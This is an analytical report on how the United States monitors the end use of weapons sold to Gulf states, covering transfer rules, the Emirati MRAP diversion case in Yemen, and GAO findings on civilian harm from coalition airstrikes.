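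In two of the 13 cases, the department recorded a favourable result before anyone had confirmed delivery. A thermal camera for the Emirati military was still with the intermediary when embassy staff called, and US customs was holding more than 100 firearms bound for Oman. The department objected that GAO was generalising from isolated cases, and said it had confirmed that both transactions were genuine. The objection about generalising has some merit, because the sample was small and GAO had chosen five of the 13 cases deliberately. But a post-shipment check is supposed to establish more than whether an order is genuine, and the department had asked for confirmation of receipt in both cases.

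The department waited three years to ask about a shipment of night-vision devices to Qatar. By then the commercial buyer had moved, and embassy staff could not find the devices. In Saudi Arabia, a GAO team accompanied an embassy official who tried to count 766 devices in May 2011. Saudi officials told him that the devices were with units all over the country. By July the embassy had written confirmation of where all but 128 were, but it still had not matched any serial numbers.

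### How many commercial sales get a check

The State Department conducted 169 Blue Lantern checks in the six Gulf states over fiscal years 2005 to 2010, by GAO's count:

| Country | Before licence | After shipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 41 | 46 | 87 |
| Saudi Arabia | 15 | 27 | 42 |
| Kuwait | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Oman | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Bahrain | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Qatar | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The department approved 11,754 licences for the same countries in those years, so it made about 14 checks for every 1,000 licences, only eight of them after shipment. This ratio is approximate because goods can be delivered up to four years after a licence is approved. The UAE's large share probably reflects worry about middlemen more than about the Emirati military, since Congress had cited the country as a transit point for illicit exports to Iran.

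The worldwide share was similar in fiscal year 2020, at around 1 percent of licences and applications, according to the National Law Review. In fiscal year 2025, the latest available, the department began checks on more than 390 authorisations or applications in 82 countries. Roughly 20 of these checks, or 5 percent, were in North Africa and the Middle East. The six Gulf states alone averaged 28 a year from 2005 to 2010, so their 2025 total was below that average even if all the region's checks were in the Gulf, which is unlikely.

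In 2025, 33 percent of the cases the department closed in the region were unfavourable, compared with 27 percent worldwide. The regional rate in 2024 was 55.3 percent, the highest of any region. Officials choose suspicious transactions to check, and the region includes many countries besides the Gulf monarchies, so these rates do not measure how often Gulf exports are diverted. Because there are so few cases, a few uncooperative companies can also change the rate substantially, so the fall from 2024 to 2025 is weak evidence of better compliance.

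### The same goggles under two systems

Night-vision devices allow a direct comparison of the two programmes, because Gulf governments bought them through both channels and sometimes issued them to the same forces. Pentagon staff tracked the FMS devices by serial number and counted them repeatedly. The State Department had no such register for devices sold commercially. GAO identified 34 licences under which companies had shipped 8,757 portable devices to the Gulf in fiscal years 2005 to 2010, all with conditions on security and accounting. The department checked nine of the licences, covering 2,242 devices, and did no second post-shipment check on any of them. It did not check any portable thermal imagers, which work in complete darkness.

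As a result, the older night vision equipment got more attention. Pentagon staff in Saudi Arabia were counting thousands of second-generation devices from the early 1990s, but there was no comparable count of the more than 11,000 third-generation devices the State Department had licensed for the Saudi defence ministry since 2005. Both departments agreed to bring their approaches closer together. The State Department added that neither it nor the embassies had enough staff to check every export, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Government fails to keep eye on night vision goggles in Mideast*.

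The Pentagon had just relaxed its own rules. From October 2011, devices bought before 1991 moved to routine monitoring, and those bought in the following decade needed only one more full count before moving too. This was a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it narrowed the gap only by checking the old goggles less.

### Missing figures and wartime checks

DSCA does not appear to publish its compliance ratings for Gulf buyers or the share of yearly counts that each office completes on time, although its database has been able to produce that share since 2011. The worldwide totals are of little help. The National Law Review reports that US staff made more than 2,000 physical security checks covering over 217,000 articles in fiscal year 2020. It calls these compliance visits, but most must have been ordinary inspections by local offices, since DSCA planned compliance visits to fewer than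 20 countries for the following year.

Without newer figures for each country, the 2011 pattern is a reasonable guide to which weapons Americans manage to count, because missiles in a few guarded bunkers are still easier to find than equipment that soldiers carry. The 80 percent figure is much less useful after 15 years of further purchases and rule changes.

War makes weapons harder to check, even those stored in bunkers. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Responses to Inquiries on GAO Report Regarding Civilian Harm in Yemen*, officials attributed most monitoring problems to staff being unable to reach the weapons, sometimes because of fighting. In Israel, the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the articles under enhanced monitoring by November 2024, down from 69 percent before the Gaza war, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*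 (2025). The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) blamed staff shortages as well as wartime conditions. The Intercept (2025) reported that monitoring in Ukraine, where early reviews had also found gaps, improved markedly during the war as the United States added staff.

The Gulf offices faced a similar test when the war with Iran began in February 2026. The latest Blue Lantern figures end five months earlier, so they cannot show whether the war interrupted checks. The emergency determination in the Congressional Record waived congressional review of the new Gulf sales, but the legal duty to monitor the weapons is separate. The usual counts would still apply to any of those weapons under enhanced monitoring, unless DSCA's director had changed the rules for the area.

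## Limits on passing weapons to others

A Gulf government must get written consent from the State Department before it sells, lends or gives away US-supplied weapons. US officials call any such handover a third-party transfer, which the Defense Security Cooperation University (DSCU) textbook defines as passing on title, physical possession or control. The textbook also treats a change of use as a transfer, so a government needs consent to move an American military vehicle from an army unit to a civilian police force, or to put a retired one in a museum.

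### Asking for consent

The Office of Regional Security and Arms Transfers, part of the State Department's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, handles requests to transfer weapons sold through Foreign Military Sales. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls handles transfer requests for weapons sold commercially. To request a transfer of a Foreign Military Sales weapon, the owner sends a signed letter, a standard questionnaire and written promises from the proposed recipient.

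The questionnaire in DSCA's manual has 15 items. The owner describes the weapons, gives serial numbers for significant military equipment, and states when and how it acquired them, what they originally cost and why it wants to part with them. It also names the recipient and any middleman, and says whether the transfer is temporary or permanent. It must also describe how the recipient plans to use the weapons, if it knows.

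The recipient's promises, called assurances, are similar to those the original buyer made. The signatory must be able to bind the recipient's whole government, and usually comes from the foreign ministry. If the defence ministry signs, the US embassy in that country must confirm in writing that the signature is binding. The State Department will not consider a transfer request without acceptable assurances. Governments can also sign blanket assurances that cover future transfers from other US partners.

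State then decides case by case. According to DSCU, it approves a transfer only if the United States would itself supply the weapon to the receiving country and the recipient will identify the final user. A Gulf government that bought the weapons with its own money keeps the proceeds of an approved sale.

For larger transfers, State must also give Congress 30 days' notice. The thresholds apply to the original cost of the weapons:

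| Recipient | Major defence equipment | Other articles, training or services |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand | $25 million | $100 million |
| All others, including the Gulf states and Yemen | $14 million | $50 million |

As with a new sale, Congress can use the 30 days to block the transfer. Approved transfers worth $1 million or more also go into a quarterly report to Congress.

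Suppose the UAE wanted to lend 100 armoured vehicles to a Yemeni army brigade, and each had cost $122,000, roughly the average price in a 2020 sale to the UAE. Yemen's foreign ministry would sign the assurances, and State would have to consider whether the United States itself would send such vehicles to Yemen. The loan would be worth $12.2 million, which is below both thresholds, so State could approve it without notifying Congress in advance. Congress would learn of it in the next quarterly report.

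A loan to a militia would be harder to approve. The manual lets governments request transfers to non-state groups, and the State Department considers such requests case by case. If the recipient is a private entity, the government with legal authority over it must add its own assurances. In Yemen that would be the internationally recognised government, which by August 2019 was fighting separatists backed by the UAE.

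### Why lending vehicles to a militia is a transfer

The promise not to transfer weapons exempts the buyer's own officers, employees and agents. Militia fighters are not officers or employees of the buyer's government in any ordinary sense, so a government that equips them without US consent would have to argue that they are its agents. DSCA's current manual limits the term "agent" to freight forwarders, which are companies that arrange shipping. The transfer clause in DSCA's published assurances excludes transportation agencies but does not otherwise define the word, so a government could claim that a militia under its command is its agent. The manual's definition rules this out, but the manual is guidance for American staff, and Gulf governments do not sign it.

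Lending vehicles counts as a transfer because possession changes hands, even if the lender expects them back. But a buyer's own soldiers can use its vehicles alongside a militia without breaking the promise not to transfer them. In late 2019 a State Department official said that the United States did not prohibit Gulf coalition forces from using American armoured vehicles in Yemen, according to *Under shroud of secrecy US weapons arrive in Yemen despite Congressional outrage*, a CNN report republished by the television station KVIA. The presence of an American vehicle in Yemen was therefore not evidence of a breach, and investigators had to establish who had it.

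### The Emirati armoured vehicles

The main Gulf case concerns Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs), heavy trucks that protect soldiers against roadside bombs. In 2014 the UAE agreed to a $2.5 billion deal for about 4,500 of them. According to Roque's *Unauthorised weapons transfer report fuels debate over Washington-Riyadh relations*, CNN reported on 4 February 2019 that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had passed MRAPs and other American weapons to armed groups in Yemen, using them "as a form of currency" to buy loyalty. The groups included hardline Salafi militias and fighters linked to al-Qaeda. One was the Abu al-Abbas Brigade, whose leader the US Treasury had sanctioned in 2017. Some equipment had also reached the Houthis, whom the Saudi-led coalition was fighting.

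CNN had worked on the story for 18 months. Correspondent Nima Elbagir told Poynter that its reporters got close enough to film serial numbers on the vehicles and, on one of them, an export sticker from Beaumont, Texas. Hmm Daily's *America's Excellent Weapons Are Also Victims of the War in Yemen* (2019) noted that one of CNN's concerns was that enemies could study an MRAP for weaknesses and build better bombs.

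Amnesty International, quoted by the Cato Institute, also accused the UAE of diverting armoured vehicles, mortars, rifles and machine guns to militias. Amnesty's evidence covers both European and American equipment, but only transfers of the American equipment need Washington's consent. The findings therefore support the general accusation but don't establish how many transfers involved American equipment.

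The day after CNN's report, General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, told senators that the military would have to look more closely at the allegations, according to Shephard Media. He was firm that the United States had not authorised either government to pass the equipment to anyone else in Yemen.

The UAE denied any violation. KVIA's *The US cleared the way for a new arms sale* (2020) reports an Emirati official's claim that the Giants Brigades, a Salafi militia that had received MRAPs, were "part of Yemeni forces" and under direct Emirati supervision, so the coalition possessed the vehicles collectively. Being part of Yemen's forces does not help the UAE's case, because the brigades would then have served another government and the UAE would have needed consent to equip them. Supervision is a better argument, since Emirati officers who controlled the vehicles and could take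 them back might never have given up possession.

That argument became harder to make during 2019. The UAE announced in July that it was reducing its forces in Yemen, and in August fighting broke out between southern separatists and the Yemeni government. KVIA's *American weapons ended up in the wrong hands in Yemen*, from October, describes a Caiman, one of the MRAP models in the Emirati deal, that separatists had used against government troops in that fighting. Its air conditioner had a serial number from an American company, which confirmed it had supplied the part in 2010 under a US government subcontract. CNN traced the vehicle itself to the Emirati purchase. A video also showed the Giants Brigades driving another MRAP in a convoy, apparently on the way to join the separatists.

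The UAE replied that it had directly overseen every use of US-made equipment, "except for four vehicles that were captured by the enemy". If this was true, Emirati officers had overseen the use of American vehicles against a government the United States supported.

### What the investigation did

The State Department and the Pentagon opened a joint investigation after CNN's first report. They sent a team to the UAE in September 2019 to find out what had happened to the MRAPs. In a November letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, State said "continued insufficient responses" from both Gulf governments had delayed the work, according to KVIA's *US sends investigators to UAE and Saudi*. A spokesman for the Saudi-led coalition answered that all the required information was available. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had also requested an urgent briefing in a letter posted on the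 Vote Smart website.

By early November, the US government had put the UAE's outstanding MRAP delivery on hold until the investigation ended, congressional sources told CNN. The hold did not stop vehicles from reaching Yemen through Saudi Arabia. In late October a Saudi-registered ship had unloaded American armoured vehicles at Aden, which was lawful as long as Saudi forces kept them.

The investigation lasted more than a year and ended in early 2020. Two US officials told CNN that Emirati delaying tactics were partly responsible for its length. GAO dates the focused verification of the MRAPs to 2020 and reports that officials from DSCA, State and other agencies took part. That check was either a further step after the September visit or the completion of work begun then.

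On 7 May 2020 the administration notified Congress of a proposed sale of MRAPs to the UAE, according to the Congressional Record (2020). The sale covered up to 4,569 surplus vehicles at an estimated $556 million. Janes pointed out that DSCA had announced a sale of the same number six years earlier, and CNN described the new sale as the next phase of the 2014 deal.

### What "resolved" meant

State officials told GAO in its 2022 review that they had "ultimately resolved the issue". Two years earlier, State had told some leaders in Congress that it was "satisfied no actual transfers were made" and had made sure that the UAE understood its agreements, according to a CNN source familiar with the investigation. Those lawmakers then agreed to the new sale.

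State did not publish its reasons. It may have accepted that Emirati officers kept control of the vehicles, or learned something that CNN did not know. The first explanation would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's textbook, which counts a change of possession as a transfer even if control does not change. CNN had strong evidence that militias were driving the vehicles, so State needed to explain its reported conclusion. There is also no public account of where the vehicles ended up or whether the UAE took any back.

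Officials differed in how they described the outcome. An aide to the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the State Department had repeatedly briefed staff on its investigation into "the unauthorized re-transfer of MRAPs", which implies that a transfer took place. A senior official told CNN that investigators had struggled to get the Emiratis to cooperate, and that the Emiratis did not think they had done anything wrong. The official considered this a bad sign for future compliance.

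Committee staff received briefings, and the committees' leaders reviewed the sale before its announcement, but there is no public sign of a formal violation report. Warren wrote on 14 May 2020 that, as far as she knew, the departments had sent Congress no unclassified findings. If State believed that no transfer had occurred, it would have had no violation to report.

According to GAO's 2025 study, State told Congress about three violations by foreign buyers worldwide between January 2019 and February 2025. Two were transfer violations in the same country and involved a hostile non-state group operating US-supplied vehicles. State judged both to be minor and reported them in writing. GAO does not name the country. The description could fit the vehicles that the UAE said its enemy had captured, but it could equally fit losses elsewhere. State's assurance that no transfers were made is evidence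 against the vehicles being the UAE's.

### The Saudi missiles

The Saudi case involved two TOW-2A anti-tank guided missiles. GAO describes an allegation that Saudi Arabia airdropped them into Yemen in 2015 and lost control of them. According to Hmm Daily, CNN's February 2019 report also mentioned a Saudi airdrop of TOW missiles in an area where al-Qaeda fighters could get them.

If Saudi Arabia meant the airdropped missiles for its Yemeni allies, handing them over was a transfer and needed US consent. If it meant them for its own troops and they landed elsewhere, it had broken its promise to keep them secure. GAO does not say which of these possibilities investigators considered.

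The allegation surfaced in 2018, three years after the drop. DSCA, State and other agencies carried out a focused verification from 2019 through 2020, by which time they could not expect to find the missiles where they had landed. They could still check Saudi records and the remaining stock, but may have had little to compare them with. DSCU's list of weapons under enhanced monitoring includes a newer version of the missile, the TOW-2B, but not the TOW-2A. Unless DSCA had added stricter terms to the Saudi contract, US personnel did not have to count these missiles every year.

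GAO gives no finding for the Saudi case and mentions no penalty. CNN asked Saudi officials in 2020 whether the United States had cleared Saudi Arabia, as it had cleared the UAE, but they did not respond.

### Jordan and Libya

Some Gulf transfers go through official channels. The State Department's inspector general reviewed 22 transfers of precision-guided weapons involving Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, including one of laser-guided bombs from the UAE to Jordan, according to Middle East Eye's *US did not 'assess risks' of civilian casualties in Saudi arms sale*. Jordan is an easier recipient than a Yemeni militia because its government can sign assurances and itself buys American weapons.

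The evidence of unauthorised transfers to Libya is much weaker. DefenseMirror's *UAE cleared to buy up to 4,569 Armored Vehicles for $556M* mentions that the UAE's American MRAPs were reportedly used there, but gives no date, unit or serial number. Without those details, the claim does not even establish that the vehicles left Emirati possession.

### How well the rule is enforced

The United States arguably enforces the limits on transfers better than the other conditions. State officials told GAO that they had investigated every allegation of unauthorised transfers in Yemen by Saudi Arabia and the UAE. But neither State nor the Pentagon could give GAO an example of an investigation into whether the two countries had used FMS weapons there for unauthorised purposes. The MRAP investigation also came with a hold on deliveries, whereas the Department of Defense told Warren in 2022 that since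 2012 State had not told it to pause, reduce or cancel any FMS case or delivery because of an investigation into unauthorised use. The Biden administration did pause two pending sales of precision-guided weapons to Saudi Arabia, but because of concern about civilian casualties in Yemen, not because of such an investigation.

Transfers are easier to investigate than the legitimacy of an airstrike because they can leave physical evidence. Investigators can use the serial number on a militia's vehicle to link it to a contract, and then need to find out whether anyone permitted the transfer. To decide whether an airstrike was legitimate self-defence, they need to know about the target and the intelligence behind the attack, and the buyer controls most of that information.

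But the government can investigate a transfer only if it hears about it. The MRAP investigation followed a television report, and GAO does not credit American inspectors with discovering the missile drop. Neither MRAPs nor TOW-2As appear on DSCU's enhanced list, so yearly counts probably did not cover the weapons in either case. Only two of the 158 incidents worldwide in DSCA's tracker came from US officials reporting what they had learned through intelligence channels. Even if State has investigated every allegation, as it claims, it may have missed many transfers that nobody reported.

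The penalty was also small. If the hold lasted until the new sale, it delayed the UAE's vehicles by at least six months, but it did not reduce the number the UAE could buy. Other sales continued during the investigation. In May 2019, three months after CNN's first report, the administration declared an emergency to speed up $8.1 billion of arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other countries. *American Weapons in the Wrong Hands* (Vittori 2019) had called for extra checks and controls on exports to both Gulf states.

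The suspension of night-vision sales in 2011 led the Saudi defence ministry to comply within months. In the later MRAP case, the UAE resisted for a year, admitted nothing in public, and then received approval to buy more of the same vehicles.

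## Limits on how weapons are used: the air war in Yemen

The buyer's promise about what it will use the weapons for is the hardest to verify, because the buyer controls most of the evidence about an airstrike and the explosion destroys the bomb.

Thousands of airstrikes by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen raised the question of whether the use of US weapons was permitted. The UN estimated that the coalition carried out about 23,000 airstrikes up to August 2021, but the estimate does not distinguish strikes with American weapons from the rest.

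### What counts as misuse

In 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the State Department and the Department of Defense what they meant by unauthorised use. Both replied that it was any use outside the purposes in the Arms Export Control Act (AECA) without written US consent. The act does not define legitimate self-defence, so this answer does not settle when a use in self-defence is authorised. GAO found the same year that neither department defines "misuse" or "unauthorized use" in its policies. Officials at both said that a use that harms civilians would not necessarily be misuse.

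The officials' argument has some basis in law. A strike that kills civilians can comply with the laws of war if the attacker aimed at a military target, took feasible precautions, and did not expect civilian losses out of proportion to the military gain. Bombing a wedding could be a crime or an honest mistake, and photographs of the damage may not show which. A buyer can also break its promise with a strike that kills only enemy soldiers, if the war is neither legitimate self-defence nor fought for another permitted purpose.

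The reporting rules are also unclear. The Pentagon's manual requires security cooperation offices to report any sign that a buyer has used American weapons against "anything other than legitimate military targets". DSCA officials told GAO they would expect a report of civilian harm only if the office had credible information that the buyer had violated the law of war. An officer who hears that a bomb hit a market might conclude that the manual requires a report but that DSCA would not expect one.

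Staff at the US Military Training Mission in Saudi Arabia told GAO that everything the United States sells the kingdom through Foreign Military Sales (FMS) must be for defensive purposes. When GAO asked how they distinguished defensive equipment from offensive, they could not give a definition.

Congress also passed the Leahy laws, which forbid US assistance to a foreign military unit if there is credible information that it committed a gross violation of human rights, but these laws largely do not cover weapons sold to the Gulf. According to GAO's *Human Rights* (2025), officials do not carry out Leahy vetting for weapons that a country buys with its own money, as Saudi Arabia and the UAE do. In 2024 the Biden administration began requiring written assurances that recipients would respect humanitarian law, but only for weapons bought with US funds. The Trump administration rescinded that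 policy in February 2025.

### GAO's study of Yemen

Congress ordered GAO's 2022 study in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. The auditors worked from March 2021 to April 2022. They interviewed current and former advisers, as well as officials in Washington, at US Central Command and in the security cooperation offices in both countries. They also examined the Pentagon's records on suspected violations and four assessments that embassy staff wrote to support proposed Saudi sales. They chose those four partly because the weapons might be used in the Yemen war, so the sample is not representative. GAO also asked for three assessments of Emirati sales, but State could not find them for nine months.

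DSCA confirmed that neither security cooperation office had reported Saudi Arabia or the UAE using American weapons in Yemen for unauthorised purposes or against illegitimate targets. State could not provide evidence that it had investigated any such use. These findings cover FMS weapons in fiscal years 2015 to 2021 and do not show what State did about weapons sold commercially.

In interviews, officers at the Training Mission said they did not track how the Saudis used their equipment, or even whether they used it in Yemen, and generally did not consider past use when preparing new sales. Central Command officials did not know how the offices would get the information they were supposed to report. DSCA officials were unsure that the offices should do this reporting at all, since the offices see little of the buyer's operations and have few people to spare.

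In some of the four Saudi assessments, embassy staff noted that the kingdom might use the bombs in Yemen. They discussed the risk to civilians in only one, and briefly, and in two they wrote that no extra training was necessary. State's inspector general had already criticised the department in 2020 for not fully assessing the risk of casualties from precision-guided weapons.

The US government had some information about how the weapons were used. The Defense Intelligence Agency covered the use of some equipment in Yemen in a classified 2021 report, and State Department officials followed press reports and intelligence. GAO complained that nobody had used such information to decide whether a buyer had broken its agreement.

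State objected in writing that GAO's draft contained "significant factual and analytical errors". It said that it and other agencies had routinely investigated reports of civilian harm, breaches of the laws of war, and unauthorised use and transfer of weapons, and that it already weighed serious allegations of civilian harm before approving new sales. GAO reviewed the extra documents State supplied and replied that they did not fundamentally change its findings. The investigations GAO had seen concerned the transfer of weapons rather than their use.

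GAO made the stronger argument, because one documented investigation into how the weapons were used would have answered its criticism, and State did not produce one. State's point about new sales is still important. It had paused two munitions sales to Saudi Arabia over civilian harm without needing to find a violation. Such a review can change what a buyer gets next, but it does not establish whether the buyer kept its promise about weapons it already had.

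### The same gap in Central America

GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of equipment given to El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, showed that the problem extended beyond Yemen. Pentagon officials told the auditors that Golden Sentry is not designed to prevent or identify misuse, although its guidance includes this as a goal. They expected to learn of misuse from journalists or other outsiders. But GAO reports that the department had earlier pointed to Golden Sentry when a member of Congress asked how it would catch governments misusing less conspicuous equipment.

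Relying on outsiders works only if someone follows up on what they publish. Neither department investigated a 2018 article about Honduran military police using US-made rifles to injure and kill civilians. State officials were not sure whether the rifles had come through a commercial sale or a Pentagon programme.

Guatemala was a rare case in which the Pentagon concluded that a recipient had misused equipment. In August 2018, seven armed Jeeps that the Pentagon had supplied circled the US embassy and then parked outside a UN-backed anti-corruption commission. After more such incidents, the Pentagon stopped giving equipment and training to the task forces concerned and held back 38 more Jeeps. The Jeeps were not subject to Golden Sentry, but American officials could see them from the embassy, which they cannot do with bombs dropped in northern Yemen.

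GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry provides the "reasonable assurance" about how weapons are used that the law requires. The Pentagon agreed in 2022, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in 2026. Pentagon officials said a study of the programme's scope, finished in 2025, might lead to changes.

### Two strikes with American-made bombs

On 8 October 2016, coalition aircraft bombed a funeral hall in Sana'a, the Yemeni capital, and killed more than 100 people. Human Rights Watch studied photographs and video of bomb fragments from the site and concluded that the fragments appeared to come from a GBU-12 Paveway II, an American 500-pound laser-guided bomb. The coalition's investigators blamed false information from a Yemeni military source about a gathering of Houthi leaders, and said that the air operations centre had ordered the strike without the coalition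 command's approval. The Obama administration announced a review of its support for the coalition and later paused some sales.

On 9 August 2018, a coalition bomb hit a bus full of schoolchildren in Dahyan, in northern Yemen. CNN showed images of a fragment to munitions experts, who identified the weapon from the markings as a laser-guided Mk 82, a 500-pound bomb made by Lockheed Martin. Defense Secretary James Mattis sent a general to Riyadh to look into the strike. In September the coalition admitted error and took responsibility for the attack, which had killed more than 40 children, according to a State Department memo cited by GAO.

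Outsiders therefore identified both weapons from pictures, each within about ten days. The US government responded with diplomacy and, after the funeral strike, a policy review. But GAO's finding covers the dates of both attacks, which means the State Department could not show that it had investigated either one as a possible breach of the sale agreements.

A fragment is good evidence of a bomb's model and manufacturer, but weaker evidence of how the coalition got the bomb, which could have come through FMS, a commercial sale or a logistics agreement. In 2015 the Pentagon supplied the UAE with about $2 million of general-purpose bombs under a logistics agreement, and the UAE had US approval to pass them to Saudi Arabia for operations in Yemen. The legal duty to monitor end use does not apply to supplies under such agreements.

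A weapon fragment also cannot show whether the attack broke the buyer's promise to use the weapon only for agreed purposes. American officials would have needed the coalition's targeting records to determine that. They had good reason to ask for those records after the coalition said that the funeral strike was based on bad intelligence and lacked approval.

### The coalition's own investigations

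The coalition investigates its own strikes through the Joint Incidents Assessment Team, whose members come from the countries taking part in the war. A State Department adviser helped set up the team, which examines complaints of civilian harm and recommends ways to avoid a repeat. By December 2021 it had completed 233 investigations, according to a State Department cable, or about one for every hundred airstrikes, based on the UN's estimate of the number of strikes. That ratio alone doesn't show how diligent the team was, since many strikes may have harmed no civilians.

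The results are more telling. A State cable from March 2021 covers 219 investigations completed since October 2019:

| Outcome | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Team reported the results at press briefings | 48 |
| Team found the coalition responsible for civilian casualties | 8 |
| Team found the coalition responsible for damage to civilian property | 4 |
| Team recommended holding officers legally accountable | 2 |

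The team found the coalition responsible in at most a quarter of the 48 cases it made public. It recommended compensation, as appropriate, in those cases. GAO gives no results for the other 171.

From 2018, a group of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council published detailed accounts of dozens of coalition airstrikes that killed or injured civilians, including hospital patients, wedding guests and children on buses. In September 2021 the group reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that individuals in the coalition, particularly from Saudi Arabia, may have carried out strikes that broke the laws of war and might amount to war crimes. This standard is lower than proof in court but is a reasonable threshold for opening an investigation.

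The group also criticised the coalition's investigators, who had often attributed civilian deaths to "technical error". The coalition had made no apparent changes to its procedures, which the group said raised serious doubts about the coalition's commitment to humanitarian law. If the same error keeps recurring, either the investigators have misidentified its cause or nobody has acted on their findings. In October 2021 the Human Rights Council voted against renewing the group's mandate, which removed a source that State could have used.

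### The certifications Congress required

A defence authorisation act that became law on 13 August 2018, four days after the school bus strike, linked American refuelling of coalition aircraft to the coalition's conduct. The Secretary of State had to certify after 30, 180 and 360 days that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were taking demonstrable action to reduce harm to civilians, which included complying with agreements on US weapons. If the secretary could not certify this, the United States had to stop paying for most refuelling of coalition aircraft on missions in Yemen.

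The secretary made the first certification on 10 September. In the supporting memorandum, State wrote that both governments were following the relevant agreements and laws "with rare exception". It did not say what the exceptions were or whether they concerned use, transfer or security. Several members of Congress wrote in October to ask how the secretary could certify compliance while admitting exceptions, and how the coalition could be reducing civilian casualties when they were rising. State replied that the coalition had added a no-strike list to its target planning, changed its rules of engagement on American advice and investigated some incidents.

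In November the United States and Saudi Arabia agreed to end the refuelling. State's lawyers then decided that the second and third certifications, due in February and August 2019, were no longer necessary, and State never submitted them. Their reading has some logic, because the penalty for not certifying was losing the refuelling money. GAO answered that Congress had required the certifications whether or not refuelling continued. GAO reports that by April 2026 State had given Congress several briefings on Yemen, but officials acknowledged that these had not covered the points in the certification.

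The same act required the Pentagon to review whether coalition partners had violated the laws of armed conflict in Yemen. The Pentagon delivered its report to Congress on time, but when GAO asked for a copy in April 2021, officials took almost ten months to find one. The parts GAO has publicly assessed deal with the treatment of detainees, not airstrikes.

### The case against monitoring combat

The Pentagon does not plan to start monitoring how buyers use weapons in combat. It told Warren that this would not be feasible because there are too many weapons and too few staff, and inspectors would face danger and could not reach the fighting. US law also bars personnel who support foreign sales from performing combat duties. Officials told GAO that buyers are sovereign states and differ in how much information they will share. The State Department wrote to Warren that it was "generally unable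 to conclusively resolve" allegations of war crimes because it received too little information.

The Pentagon also argued that focusing on American weapons would be too narrow. Officials prefer to look at a partner's operations as a whole, because they say it should avoid harming civilians whatever equipment it uses. In response to the Central American audit, the Pentagon said it relied on a buyer's assurances and on the buyer's "strong self-interest" in keeping Washington willing to approve future sales. It believes most problems come from misunderstandings and end in consultation.

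These are good reasons not to send American observers to every airstrike, but weaker reasons not to investigate afterwards. *Promoting Civilian Protection during Security Assistance* (Lewis 2019), a study for the research organisation CNA, proposed a more modest system in which officials would record all reports of civilian casualties from the start of a war, then reconstruct selected incidents from government data and outside sources. The buyer could pay for this through the price of the weapons. The State Department had briefly tried something similar, but without dedicated resources. Human Rights Watch and CNN had already shown that part of this work could be done from a distance.

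Lewis's plan also does not require proof of a crime. If a partner's strikes kept killing civilians, the United States would cut its operational help, offer more advice, and restore the help once the results improved. Officials could act on casualty counts, which are easier to establish than a commander's intent. But the plan would not enforce the promise in the sale contract, and the AECA penalties would still depend on a finding that the buyer had broken it.

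The self-interest argument holds only if a buyer believes that misuse would have consequences for it. Buyers have little reason to believe this, since no FMS case was paused over an investigation into how weapons were used between 2012 and 2022. The State Department suggested to Warren that some governments drop requests they expect it to refuse, but it conceded that such decisions would be invisible, so nobody can say how often this happens.

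### Whether American advice reduced the harm

The other argument for staying close to the buyer is that American advisers can make its air force more careful. The United States tried this in several ways:

- A State Department adviser analysed civilian harm and worked with the Saudi military at various times between October 2015 and April 2017.
- American officers in a joint planning cell advised on the laws of war until the cell closed in 2016.
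- US Air Forces Central Command, the regional air headquarters, has held quarterly seminars for Saudi officers since October 2018. More than 100 people attended one in March 2021 that covered how to validate targets.
- Both countries bought training in estimating collateral damage. From November 2019, Pentagon policy required buyers of certain munitions to have such skills or acquire them with the weapons.

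The best evidence that advice worked is an assessment by US Air Forces Central Command covering October 2017 to February 2019. It reported clear and substantial progress by Saudi forces in intelligence, strike preparation, command and investigations. But the command was assessing its own programme, and the school bus strike happened during that period. The assessment cited as one sign of improvement a more rigorous press conference by the coalition's investigators the day after an American seminar, which is weak evidence of safer bombing.

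Lewis found that American efforts temporarily reduced the frequency of strikes that harmed civilians. Washington did not sustain the advice, but it continued arms sales and operational support. The former State adviser also described a temporary improvement to GAO, and thought the training was ultimately ineffective. Lewis advised the coalition for State and may be the person GAO interviewed, so the two accounts should not count as independent.

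The adviser's explanation was that the Americans had concentrated on the wrong kind of strike. Deliberate strikes are planned in advance, with time to check the target, while dynamic strikes are launched against something that has just appeared, usually within the day. In the adviser's judgement, dynamic strikes caused the vast majority of the civilian casualties inflicted by the coalition, but much of the Pentagon's training dealt with deliberate ones. US Air Forces Central Command acknowledged that its officers had no access to the Saudi cell that ran dynamic strikes.

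GAO asked the Pentagon to assess the whole effort. Officials objected that it would be unfair to judge a narrow programme by everything the Saudi military did. That is reasonable, but it also means they cannot credit the programme with a general fall in casualties. In July 2024 they reported that the Saudi joint command had become better at planning strikes and investigating alleged violations over the previous five years. A truce had been in place for the last two of those years, so little bombing had occurred that could test the improvement. By March 2026 officials said they had needed to shift priorities, and GAO still considered the assessment incomplete.

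### The 2023 guidance on civilian harm

GAO's Yemen study did produce one new procedure. In August 2023 State issued the Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance, its first detailed process for handling reports that a foreign government had harmed civilians with American weapons. The bureaus for political-military affairs and human rights ran it jointly, in three stages:

1. **Incident analysis.** Staff decided whether it was more likely than not that the incident had harmed civilians and involved an American weapon in the hands of an authorised government.
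2. **Policy assessment.** They considered whether the incident had broken international law or the sale agreement, and what State had to do or should do in response.
3. **Action.** They drew up a plan and sought approval for it within the department.

This design addressed a weakness in the old arrangements by letting staff open a case on evidence of harm involving an American weapon and wait until the second stage to consider whether there had been a violation. But the guidance applied to new reports, so the State Department did not have to review the strikes of 2015 to 2021 that had prompted it.

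State expected to finish each case within two months. By 4 April 2025 it had received 634 reports, most of them from the war between Israel and Hamas, and GAO found them at these points in the process:

| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Closed after the first stage | 54 |
| Waiting for the first stage to begin | 473 |
| Under review in the first stage | 98 |
| In policy assessment | 2 |
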